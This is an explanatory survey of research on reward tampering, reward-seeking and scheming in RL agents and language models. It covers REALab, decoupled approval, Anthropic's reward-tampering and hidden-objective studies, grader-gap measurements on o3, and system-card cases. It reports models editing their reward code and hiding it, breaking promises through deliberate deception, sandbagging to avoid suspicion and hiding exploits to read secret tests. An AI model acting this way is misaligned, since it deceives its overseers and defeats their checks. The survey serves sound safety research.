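*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) is a simulated 3D world where agents can tamper with their feedback by moving objects. Most simulators send the reward through a channel that the agent cannot tamper with. In REALab, the relative position of two blocks stores the reward, and the agent can pick the blocks up and carry them away.

In one task, agents could collect small apples worth 1 each, or unlock a door and reach a large apple worth 10. Agents that had learned from different kinds of feedback behaved differently:

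- **Reward:** this agent went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples.
- **Demonstrations:** this agent imitated a skilled policy. It collected apples and left the blocks alone.
- **Value advice:** this agent received a score for how good each action was in the long run, and always chose the action with the highest immediate score. It collected apples until one led it right up to a block, which it then picked up.

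The third agent did not go looking for the blocks because the trip would not have raised its score at once.

Kumar and colleagues can measure how far a reading differs from the value the simulator wrote, but they say they have no principled way to tell whether an agent is actively tampering or just failing to keep its feedback intact. The agents' motives are even less clear, because moving the blocks had produced high readings during training, so carrying them could be a habit. Researchers could freeze the first agent and reverse the blocks, so that its usual way of carrying them lowered the reading. An agent acting out of habit would carry them as before, whereas one trying to raise the reading should change direction.

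### Asking about one action and taking another

The first agent learned to carry the blocks because it received the altered reward for the same action that altered it. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, break this connection. In each state s, the policy picks two actions independently. The agent carries out the first, a, and asks a supervisor how good the second, k, would be. The algorithm then updates only the probability of k:

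θ ← θ + η d ∇ log π(k | s)

Here θ again stands for the policy's parameters, and d is the approval that reaches the agent, including the effects of any tampering.

Suppose our robot delivers a parcel half the time and touches the battery to the wire the other half. The supervisor gives delivering a score of 1 and using the battery a score of 0, but the battery adds 10 to whatever score is on the wire. If the robot asks about the action it takes, delivering gets 1 and using the battery gets 10, so training reinforces using the battery. If it chooses which action to ask about independently of the action it takes, the battery inflates half of the answers to either question. Questions about delivering then average (1 + 11)/2 = 6 and questions about the battery average (0 + 10)/2 = 5. Delivering still scores 1 more than using the battery, as it would without tampering.

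The proof is short. If tampering adds an amount c that does not depend on the question, its average contribution to the update is

E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

and the second factor is always zero. The supervisor doesn't have to recognise the battery as tampering, only to see that using it delivers nothing.

The method fails if tampering affects some questions more than others. If the battery added 10 only to answers about the battery, those answers would still average 5, while answers about delivering would average 1. The supervisor must also be able to judge an action's long-term consequences, because the agent does not plan ahead.

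In REALab, standard agents tampered, while the decoupled agents avoided tampering and still did the task well. This result fits the explanation that block-carrying was a trained habit, since the blocks were just as easy to reach and the only difference was which actions training strengthened. It doesn't show whether an agent that already valued a high reading would leave the blocks alone.

### Tampering by language models

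Language models have read about reward functions, so a model could tamper with one without first discovering by chance how to do so. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) reports an early test of this, which Turner cited for its low rate of tampering. The researchers trained a model on tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat, from echoing a user's political views to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to a version of its own code, including the part that set its reward. It had never had this access in training.

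The model tampered with its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%), and in seven of these it also hid what it had done. A model trained only to be helpful never attempted this in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have tampered in about 137.

The earlier training clearly affected the tampering, although it had never rewarded that act. The model may have been extending a habit, since altering a checklist and altering a reward function both make work look better than it is. Training the model not to flatter users substantially reduced the tampering but did not eliminate it. Either a weaker habit or a weaker interest in reward could explain the reduction. The cover-ups suggest that the model sometimes expected someone to object, though seven cases are weak evidence.

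The conditions favoured tampering, because Anthropic had told the model that it was in training and let it reason in private. To test whether the model tampers for reward or from a general habit of falsifying records, researchers could add a second record that has no effect on reward. The model should be able to alter this record just as easily to make its work look better. A model with the general habit should alter both records, while one that wanted only reward should leave the second alone.

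More direct evidence that training can teach a model to control its own reward comes from *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, by David Africa and Hans Ethan Ting. They first prove when controlling the measurement beats doing the task. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, one action always produces an observed reward of 1, and honest work earns at most r < 1 on average. An agent that manipulates the measurement at every step gets the highest possible return, 1/(1 − γ). Doing one honest action first and then acting optimally earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

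1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r

If honest work earns at most 0.8, the agent gives up at least 0.2 in reward with each honest step. The result follows almost directly from the assumptions, including that manipulation is always available and always works. As with the card, an agent might do better to stay honest if manipulation put its future reward at risk.

Africa and Ting then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do simple arithmetic and summarise news articles. In one condition, an external measure of accuracy set the reward. In another, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

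When Llama's grade for its own summaries set its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, but its accuracy was only about 0.05, compared with 0.20 under external grading. Its average grade exceeded its average accuracy by about 0.92. This gap was already about 0.55 when the grade didn't affect the reward, so control over the reward accounts for only about 0.37 of it, and ordinary overconfidence accounts for the rest.

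The gap was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. Africa and Ting suggest that manipulation is more attractive when a task is ambiguous and honest work earns less reward. But the gap also depends on how well the model does the task. A model that always gives itself full marks and is right 80% of the time cannot have a gap above 0.2.

Self-grading also differs from the proof in that the model gives both an answer and a grade, so it doesn't have to choose between doing the task and controlling the reward. The reward doesn't penalise accuracy, but it gives the model no reason to improve, because a good answer with a grade of 1 earns as much as nonsense with a grade of 1. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

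As with hard-coded test answers, training would have made high grades more common whatever the models valued. To test whether the grading is more than a habit, Africa and Ting could freeze the trained model and tell it that a low grade will now earn a high reward. If it still gave itself full marks, it would probably be repeating what it had learned. If it switched to low grades, it might be pursuing the reward, or just treating the new rule as an instruction.

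## Why training might select agents that seek reward

Because training rewards behaviour whatever the motive behind it, several researchers have tried to work out which motives it is most likely to strengthen.

### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris set out the general argument in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They treat a trained model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that affect what the model does. A pattern has a lot of influence if it changes the model's choices substantially and in many contexts. They define motivation behaviourally, so a pattern counts as a motivation for X if it pushes the model towards actions that it predicts will lead to X.

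The argument follows a causal chain:

action → reward → reinforcement → influence in deployment → long-run effects

The patterns that training reinforces shape what the model does in deployment. A motive is "fit" if the actions it favours reliably lead training to reinforce that motive, so that it influences what the model does in deployment.

Training can select models with very different motives. One model might want reward itself, which comes early in the causal chain. Another might want the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, a standard example of an arbitrary goal, which comes at the end of the chain. If this model understands that it can make paperclips only after deployment, it will also try to earn reward. A third model might want neither but have habits that happen to score well.

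A model with the motive its developers intended may get less reward than one that seeks reward. If one of a coding task's ten tests is wrong, a model that wants to write correct programs gets 0.9, and one that wants reward gets 1. The intended motive could still survive, because training usually stops well before behaviour is optimal. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without learning hacks that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them.

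### The number in the log file

One of their examples bears directly on displayed scores. Suppose the training software also writes each reward to a log file, but the learning algorithm does not read the log:

tests passed → reward used in training → reinforcement

tests passed → number in the log

If a model seeks a high number in the log and can't edit the log, it has to pass the tests. Passing them earns real reward, so training strengthens the motive. If the model can edit the log, it may do that instead of writing the program. Editing raises the logged number but not the real reward. Training therefore favors the motive only while the model's best way of raising the logged number also raises the real reward.

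The wall screen in our warehouse is the same kind of record. A robot that wants a high count gets as much reward as one that wants reward, until it learns to use the keypad. Suppose it normally delivers 30 parcels a shift, but only 25 when it spends time typing. If training uses a baseline of 30, it makes the typing less likely.

An editable display might therefore help developers train away a desire for high scores. But the robot could learn to leave the keypad alone and still want a high score. Training also discourages typing only if typing reduces the robot's reward, which it wouldn't if the robot typed only while waiting for a door to open.

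### Reward as an end and as a means

Ajeya Cotra made an earlier version of the selection argument in *Without specific countermeasures* (2022). She imagined a company that uses human feedback to train a model, Alex, on many kinds of task. Alex understands how the company trains it. Its human evaluators make systematic mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes gets more reward than honesty. Training therefore pushes Alex to "play the training game" by looking as safe and helpful as possible while knowingly going against people's wishes when that increases its reward. Cotra argued that if people later lost control over Alex, its best strategy would be to seize power, whether it wanted reward or something else.

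*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of "training-gamer", a model that understands the process that produces its reward and aims at some part of that process. A terminal training-gamer does this for its own sake, like an employee who likes getting good performance reviews. An instrumental one does it as a means to something else, like an employee who wants good reviews in order to get a raise. Carlsmith calls a model a "schemer" if it games training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems.

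His definition deliberately groups the sensor data, the rating and the recorded reward, because they nearly always agree in training. Højmark and colleagues, who measure this tendency in language models, call a model a "reward-seeker" if it targets its grader's judgments instead of the behaviour its designers intended. We can't tell from either definition whether such a model would choose the program's verdict or the signal on the wire if the two differed.

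The usual explanation is that a schemer seeks reward to protect its goal from training. Carlsmith compares the schemer to a music lover whose employer has connected their brain to a machine that keeps adjusting it to make them a better engineer. This person might engineer as well as they can so that the machine doesn't change anything.

A schemer's strategy of seeking reward in training to serve a long-term goal may not work. Redwood Research argues that a schemer needs extra reasoning, along the lines of "seek reward only because it serves my long-term goal". If seeking reward is always the right choice in training, the model never needs the part about its long-term goal, and that part may fade. Training updates also strengthen thoughts that are merely present when an action succeeds, so a schemer that thinks about reward at every step may come to value reward for its own sake.

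One argument for expecting schemers instead is that almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so there are many more ways to be a schemer than to want reward itself. Carlsmith doubts that this settles much, because training can search a very large space. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every other goal, 100 updates that each ruled out half of the remaining goals would overcome those odds.

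Carlsmith also roughly estimated how much computation a schemer would use and how much storage it would save. If a network can perform 10,000 steps in sequence and uses ten of them to work out that it should seek reward, that reasoning takes 0.1% of its computation. Storing a complex concept such as honesty would take at most about 0.0001% of a very large network's parameters, so a schemer saves little by having a simpler goal. The two percentages measure different resources, though, and a model with memory may not have to repeat the reasoning each time. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a model that pursues goals and understands its situation.

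### Four things a reward-seeker could want

Redwood Research uses "fitness-seeker" for a model that wants influence in deployment for its own sake, or wants something that leads closely to it, such as reward. Several goals fit this description or come close to it:

- **Return on the action:** the return that training uses to reinforce one particular action.
- **Reward on the episode:** the total reward for all the actions that share a score.
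- **Reward beyond the episode:** reward added up over many episodes, perhaps including those of other copies of the model.
- **Influence in deployment:** shaping what the deployed model does, even at the cost of reward.

Developers usually train language models with a single reward at the end of each episode. Without discounting, the return for every action then equals that reward, so a model that seeks return will behave the same way as one that seeks the reward on the episode.

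The table gives three choices that together separate every pair of goals. In the first, each action also gets its own approval score, as in MONA, and the model can gain approval for one action in a way that lowers its approval for the next. The second is a confession, in which the model reports on its earlier work. Developers sometimes reward the honesty of this report separately, which makes it an episode of its own. The third is what Redwood Research calls an "honest test", in which developers truthfully offer the model control of its reward. The first two choices don't affect deployment.

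| Choice | Return on the action | Reward on the episode | Reward beyond the episode | Influence in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 2 points for this action and cost the next one 3 | Accepts | Declines | Declines | No preference |
| Confess to a hack for 5 points, after which developers fix the flaw and later episodes earn 20 less | Accepts | Accepts | Declines | No preference |
| Get the maximum reward permanently on an isolated computer, but never be deployed | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Declines |

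These agents are idealised, and a real model could have mixed motives. The model also has to believe the offer. One that wants reward might turn down the isolated computer because it expects the developers to interrupt and retrain it.

Details of the training algorithm can also favour one goal over another. Many algorithms limit how much a single update can change an action's probability, often to about 20%. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 5, and another gives 100 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The second has a higher expected return (10). But if a reward of 5 is enough to reach the limit, the first action gets the largest possible increase in probability every time, and the second gets it only one time in ten. A model that cared about being reinforced would therefore choose the first action, even though a model that cared about return would choose the second.

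### How reasoning about reward could spread

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the selection argument into a small mathematical model. It divides attempts at a task into those in which the trained model reasons about reward and those in which it does not. Let p be the probability that it does, S its average reward when it does, and L its average reward when it doesn't. L is the "local skill", which consists of habits that work in one environment but may not help in another. The expected reward is

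p × S + (1 − p) × L

If S is greater than L, the model earns more by reasoning about reward more often, so training raises p. The toy model represents p by a number z that training can adjust, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The push on z is the slope of expected reward:

p(1 − p)(S − L)

Suppose p = 0.01, S = 1 and L = 0.5. The push is then 0.00495. Meanwhile, the model practises its local skill on 99% of its attempts. If training adjusts L in the same way, the push on local skill is

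(1 − p) × L(1 − L) = 0.2475

This is 50 times as strong. The model gets good at the task through habit before reasoning about reward can spread. Reasoning about reward loses its advantage as L approaches S. If S stays at 1, p rises only from 1% to 1.06% by the time L reaches 0.99.

Now suppose the model trains on N similar environments at once. If it learns to reason about reward in one, it becomes equally likely to do so in all of them, but it has to learn the local skill separately in each. The push on p is N times as strong, while local skill improves no faster than before. Solving the equations for this example gives a sharp change:

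| Environments | Share of attempts with reasoning about reward when L reaches 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 18 | 31% |
| 19 | 93% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% |

The "critical diversity" is the smallest number of environments for which p ends above a chosen threshold. In this example, where p starts at 1%, the critical diversity for a 50% threshold is 19. It rises to 180 if p starts at 0.1%, and to 1,792 if p starts at 0.01%. A model that is ten times less likely to think about reward at the start therefore needs about ten times as many environments to cross the threshold. *Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern, a roughly straight line on logarithmic axes, even in simulations where the environments differ from one another.

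In the full version, S also improves with practice. Reasoning about reward can then win without an initial advantage if the model gets better at it quickly enough.

The result depends on how well each kind of learning transfers. If local skills carried over between environments as well as reasoning about reward does, N would cancel out of the example, and extra environments would make no difference. One reader of the post pointed out that arithmetic probably transfers well too, and it has nothing to do with reward. More varied training should favour general skills, but it favours reasoning about reward only if such reasoning helps in ways other general skills do not.

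The toy model makes several other unrealistic assumptions. It divides attempts into those with and without reasoning about reward, but real attempts don't divide so neatly. It also assumes that practice without this reasoning doesn't improve attempts that include it, although a programmer who learns to write better code should also do better when thinking about the tests. Changing this second assumption would make training more likely to favor reasoning about reward. The same reader wanted the model to include how hard each skill is to learn, which could make that outcome more or less likely.

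The toy model also counts any reasoning about the reward process, whether about what the grader wants, what will update the trained model's weights, or what number sits in a particular memory location. It does not separate wanting reward for its own sake from seeking it as a means, so even if p rose to 93%, we would not know what the trained model valued. The post proposes testing the equations on small language models whose skills and starting habits researchers can set, because too many things vary at once in a full-scale training run.

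### A bundle of habits

A model can earn as much reward as a reward-seeker without thinking about reward. It might write special cases for tests that look wrong, flatter the people rating it and format its answers the way a reward model prefers. Mallen and Shlegeris call such a collection of behaviours a "kludge", and it is maximally fit if it covers every situation in training. Turner's account of reward as a cause of behaviour would lead us to expect something like a kludge.

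Training might favor a general motive, such as wanting reward, over a kludge of separate habits because habits fail in unfamiliar situations. When a model has no suitable habit for a new kind of task, the general motive can still guide it, and training then strengthens that motive. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward function, in which case one habit for each could be enough. Anthropic researchers have produced a model that seeks out hacks in coding tasks but behaves well in conversation.

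*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) argues that after training, a capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get reward as they became available. A model that had instead learned a bundle of habits suited to its training tasks would probably not try a strategy unlike any it had used before.

Selection does not determine which of these we get, because equally fit motives earn equal reward. The starting point can decide, as Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) shows with the update rule from the four-action example, probability times advantage over the average reward. Suppose two motives both earn 1, everything else the model might do earns 0, and the motives start with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1. The average reward is 0.3, so their updates are

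0.2 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.14 and 0.1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.07

The motive that is stronger at the start of training gets the larger update, so the gap between the motives grows. In Geodesic's simulations, models that started with different mixtures of an aligned and a misaligned motive were indistinguishable throughout training, but only those that began mostly aligned behaved well in a new environment.

Starting training with better motives may only delay the emergence of a motive that earns more reward. Geodesic also simulated a model that could solve 80% of its tasks honestly but could hack all of them. When hacking was rare at the start, the model learned the honest approach first, then switched to hacking after enough further training.

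Real training may depend on its history in more complicated ways. An AI that gets caught hacking early on might stop trying hacks and never discover a subtler one that would have worked. AIs may also change their motives by reflecting on them or sharing notes with other copies of themselves. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the original model leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on what an AI system wants.

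### Training on documents about reward hacking

If the starting point matters, the text about AI systems that a language model was trained on could affect which motives later training strengthens. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested part of this idea at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two large sets of documents. One set described a fictional Claude that tries to maximise reward and always hacks when it can. The other described a Claude that follows the user's intent and never hacks. Both sets discussed hacking without demonstrating it.

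The researchers continued training several language models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cut corners. One task, for example, was to write a very positive phone review, which the model could hack by exaggerating the phone's features. The table shows the results for two of the models. A separate language model judged the responses.

| Model and measure | Before | After documents in which Claude hacks | After documents in which Claude never hacks |
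|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the main series: hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Largest model in the main series: reasoning about getting reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku: hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku: reasoning about getting reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

The pro-hacking documents did not increase hacking in one of the other models, and the anti-hacking documents did not reduce it in another, which had trouble staying on task. The measure is also loose, because a harmless answer could count as a hack if its language was too elaborate.

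The anti-hacking documents made the largest model reason more about reward but hack less. Hu and colleagues think this is because some of the documents described following the user's intent as the best way to maximise reward. So a model can reason about reward more often and still behave better if it believes good behaviour earns reward.

Further training weakened these effects. After the simplest kind, which rewarded only the format of the answer, a Haiku model trained on the pro-hacking documents tried to overwrite the tests on programming problems in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither set. More realistic training reduced these attempts to zero or nearly zero. Small differences in ordinary hacking and in reasoning about reward sometimes remained.

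Another experiment by Hu and colleagues is more relevant to selection. They took models that showed very little reasoning about reward after further training and trained them in an environment that accepted both honest solutions and hacks. Hacking increased in all the models, but reasoning about reward became much more common in those that had been trained on the pro-hacking documents.

This fits the idea that the same rewards can strengthen different motives depending on where a model starts. It doesn't show that those models wanted reward, because the documents may have taught them to describe their behaviour in terms of reward. To find out, researchers could tell all the models that the grader now accepts only honest solutions. A model that hacked to get reward should stop, while one that hacked out of habit might continue.

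## Measuring whether a model follows its grader

If the same rewards can strengthen different motives, developers need a way to find out which motive a trained model has. Good behaviour alone doesn't show which. Suppose a model writes an honest report in each of 100 tests, and a grader would have rewarded honesty in all of them. A model motivated by honesty and a model motivated by high grades would both have passed.

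A model's written reasoning is useful but incomplete evidence of whether it follows its grader. Højmark and colleagues gave two o3 checkpoints tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. The checkpoints wrote about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took the action the grader favoured in 39–42%, so they sometimes took that action without mentioning a grader. A model can also write at length about a grader and then ignore it.

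Researchers can instead change what a model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes. A model that wants a high grade should adapt its behaviour to the new belief, while one that wants to help the user should not, as long as its beliefs about the user stay the same.

### A model built to please reward models

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes a model that Anthropic built in 2025 to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. The researchers invented 52 flaws that AI companies' reward models supposedly have, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong, and penalising answers that tell users to see a doctor. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing all 52 flaws, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

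The model began to exploit the other five flaws substantially more often, which it would have had no reason to do if it had learned only 47 habits. It also acted on flaws it had just read about in the prompt. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles and a question about one of them. A different article reported that reward models prefer code blocks, and the model sometimes put its answer in an unnecessary code block. It adopted such preferences more often when an article attributed them to reward models than to another group, such as mathematicians, so it was not just copying whatever it read.

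The model showed much less of this behaviour when the researchers left out the documents, which suggests that its beliefs about reward models were guiding it. The experiment shows that a model can follow its beliefs about a grader, but not that ordinary training produces such models, since the researchers were trying to make one.

The researchers also trained the model to hide its aim, then asked four teams who knew nothing about that aim to investigate. Three teams had access to the training data and found the documents about reward models, in one case after 90 minutes. The fourth could only prompt the model and had not found the aim after more than 70 hours of combined work. An ordinary model's training data would probably not contain such an obvious clue.

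### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, published a method that does not depend on finding a clue. Højmark and colleagues train two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders prefer one style of code and users prefer the alternative. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, with prompts that do not mention anyone's preferences.

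One choice of style concerns how to build a list in the programming language Python. A program can use a "comprehension", which is a single compact expression, or a loop that adds the items one at a time. Both work. Let R₁ be the share of answers with comprehensions from the copy that believes graders prefer them, and R₂ the share from the copy that believes graders prefer loops. Then

grader gap = R₁ − R₂

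The table shows the gap for some made-up rates.

| What the model does | R₁ | R₂ | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards what graders want | 70% | 30% | +40 points |
| Leans towards what users want | 30% | 70% | −40 points |
| Likes comprehensions whatever anyone wants | 95% | 95% | 0 |

The subtraction removes the model's own taste. However, a rate that starts at 95% can rise by only five points, so the researchers usually compare the odds instead:

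ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

For rates of 70% and 30%, this gives 1.69. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 80% counts the same as a rise from 90% to 97.3%, because both multiply the odds by four.

Documents that covered only graders' preferences would give an ambiguous result, because a model that learns that graders like comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them to please users. The researchers saw this kind of inference in early trials, when a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from its documents that EU law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and started writing comprehensions.

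Each side of a comparison has about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. They describe what graders and users prefer but never how AI models respond. This avoids a problem in Hu and colleagues' experiment, where the documents described a fictional Claude that a model could simply imitate.

### The gap over o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, all from before its safety training. They compared graders, users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law about coding style with one another, which made six pairs. With three choices of style and two directions for each pair, each checkpoint needed 36 trained copies.

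On average over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training against all three alternatives. For each alternative, the researchers estimated a probability of over 99.9% that the gap was larger at the last checkpoint than at the first. The gaps between the alternatives themselves changed much less, although the one between users and EU law probably grew too (98%).

The rise was clear on short Python problems, but on a test involving ethical dilemmas the gap between graders and users probably shrank. The probabilities account only for chance variation in the answers, not for differences between training runs, and all four checkpoints come from one reinforcement learning run. In an early check on another model, the researchers repeated the belief training five times with different samples of documents. The share of comprehensions varied by only four to six points, though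 any two samples shared more than 80% of their documents.

The gap might have grown because the late checkpoint's reasoning referred to the documents more often. On ten of the tests, about 11% of its longest reasoning passages mentioned their content, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint. The researchers therefore looked only at answers whose reasoning recalled a preference correctly, and the gap still grew. But on each of those ten tests, at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers met this condition.

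The results are also hard to interpret because the checkpoints' reasoning almost never mentioned what anyone except the grader wanted. A model that recalls that graders like comprehensions, but not that users like loops, doesn't see a conflict and may take the grader's preference as a sign of good code. Looking only at correct recollections doesn't rule this out, because an answer that recalls only the grader's preference still counts. When the researchers asked directly, all the checkpoints could usually identify what the other party wanted, so they may have taken it into account without writing it down. Still, the coding-style results are better evidence that graders influenced the model than that it knowingly sided with them against users.

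The researchers also tried an easier method, stating the conflicting preferences in the prompt. Measured this way, the gap did not grow over training, and in many comparisons it shrank. They argue that models increasingly recognise such prompts as tests. The late checkpoint was also worse at following prompt instructions in general, which would reduce its gap regardless of its motivation. These are good reasons to distrust the prompt results, but they mean that the evidence that the gap grows comes from only one method.

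### Honesty that depends on the grader

Højmark and colleagues used the same method to test whether a model's honesty depended on its grader. In a test called Broken Promises, a model can finish a programming task only by using a restricted editing tool, and to get access it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It can then keep its promise and fail the task, or break it and finish. One copy's documents described graders as rewarding finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership as demanding honesty, while the other copy's documents described the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

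| Checkpoint | Believes graders reward finishing | Believes graders reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that graders reward finishing roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68.

The late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so most of the change came from the belief that graders reward honesty. After reading documents that said this, it kept its promise 91% of the time, although the same documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. Developers who saw only this improvement might have concluded that the model had become more honest. The researchers found a similar difference on a second test, in which the model can falsify a regulatory report.

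In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership objected to broken commitments. It reasoned that the grader's tests would fail if it kept its promise, described its plan as "explicit deception" and went ahead. It had clearly not forgotten the leadership's objection in this case, but the researchers chose the transcript by hand.

### Checking the method on known models

To check that the gap measures what it should, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model: one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the gap always favoured the party that the version was trained to please. For the version trained to please graders, it favoured graders over users by 81 points.

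The version that pleased users did worse on the other three tests, where it leaned slightly towards graders. The researchers think its training was too weak to overcome the original model's lean towards graders. The gap did move towards users compared with the original, so changes in the gap seem more reliable than its absolute size. Small differences between the sets of documents could also make one party's wishes more persuasive, but they would affect every checkpoint in much the same way.

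Højmark and colleagues then tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks whose tests they could cheat. For comprehensions, the average grader gap rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 points in the version that learned to hack. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with published weights, it rose from 2 to 15 points. The documents never mentioned the hacks these models had learned. Højmark and colleagues concluded that the models had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy graders, not just a set of tricks.

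### A drive or a box of tricks

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov reached nearly the opposite conclusion about what are very probably the same two models. They tried to build training tasks in which no single trick would always work. gpt-oss-120b, which often wrote "let's cheat" before it began, still found one by replacing the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reports success.

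Both models also hacked more often than the originals in environments they had never seen, particularly in coding tasks and when the way to score was fairly obvious. But Yudelson and Ivanov found essentially no change where the models had no reward to guess at, either in their answers to questions about their character and goals or in six tests for behaviour such as sabotage and helping people with malicious aims. Kimi sometimes failed one of the six, which involved disrupting a monitor, but so did the original.

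Yudelson and Ivanov think the models learned a set of hacks and a mild inclination to use them. A model with a general drive for reward should do better wherever there is reward to gain, and these models did not. In a maze environment, for instance, they could have searched the computer's files for the reward function and exploited a flaw in it. The few times a model found the file, it exploited the flaw, but the models usually didn't look very hard.

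The two findings are compatible if the models follow a grader's wishes when they know them but make little effort to discover them. Using a comprehension instead of a loop takes a model no extra work, so even a weak preference for pleasing graders could produce a large gap. Searching through files takes many steps, and training had slightly penalised long answers. Researchers could measure the strength of the preference by making the grader's favourite style harder to use and recording how much extra work a model does before it stops using it.

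### Knowing what the tests miss

A model can exploit a grader deliberately only if it knows what the grader overlooks. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tracked how this knowledge develops, a process they call PRIME. Most of their experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a small coding model. Its reward came from an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. One loophole let a program return an object whose equality check always returns true, so it matched the correct answer. A complete set of tests, not used in training, showed whether each program worked.

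At regular intervals, the researchers showed the model the same finished programs. They asked whether each one solved its task, whether it would pass the incomplete tests and, if it was wrong, how it could still pass. The model learned to answer these questions in that order, well before it hacked regularly.

| Development | Training step |
|---|---|
| Judges whether a program solves the task | 27 |
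| Predicts whether the tests will accept it | 47 |
| Explains how a wrong program could pass | 103 |
| Hacks in at least a quarter of its own answers | 164 |

This knowledge also helped predict hacking. Among checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time, those that did best on the three questions were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later, while those that did worst were still at 5%. Monitoring the model's written reasoning would have been less informative, because it omitted about a third of what the model could explain about exploits when asked.

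However, PRIME measures an ability, not a motive. A software tester also needs to know what a set of tests misses. Beigi and colleagues showed that the ability can remain when the hacking declines. They switched one copy of the model to the complete tests at around step 180. Its hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps, but it answered the three questions as well as before. When they brought back the incomplete tests, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The retained knowledge could explain this quick return, but so could a suppressed habit.

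In a more direct test, the researchers identified patterns in the model's internal activity that accompanied good answers to the three questions, then removed them. Hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding problems hardly changed (from 61% to 59%). The knowledge those questions test therefore probably contributes to hacking. But removing the patterns had a side effect, as the model also failed the incomplete tests more often.

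### Grader awareness in released models

Companies have begun to report related measurements in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Højmark and colleagues cite several from Anthropic. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where the prompt did not refer to grading and the model never wrote about it.

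Anthropic found that unwritten reasoning about graders increased during the training of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. The model also represented easily exploited environments differently from other environments. When researchers suppressed its representation of the grader, the model earned less reward in training and its behaviour changed, mostly in style and presentation. The experiment shows that the model's awareness of the grader affected what it did.

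A model's behaviour can also show whether it is following its grader. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a case in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model trying only to maximise its score would have submitted the perfect solution, but this one considered how a person would interpret the score, perhaps to protect its reward or perhaps just to avoid getting caught.

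In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had hidden exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's secret tests. Its detected cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for a public model in that setup. The model was clearly targeting the tests, but this doesn't show whether it valued reward or had learned that such information helps.

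### What the o3 checkpoints wanted

A grader gap shows that a model acts on its beliefs about graders, but not why. Højmark and colleagues deliberately group models that pursue a grader's approval for its own sake with models that pursue it as a means to something else. Redwood Research distinguishes between goals a model could have, and the gap doesn't show which of them it has. The gap also doesn't separate the grader's verdict from the signal that reaches the learning algorithm, because nothing in the documents would lead a model to expect the two to differ.

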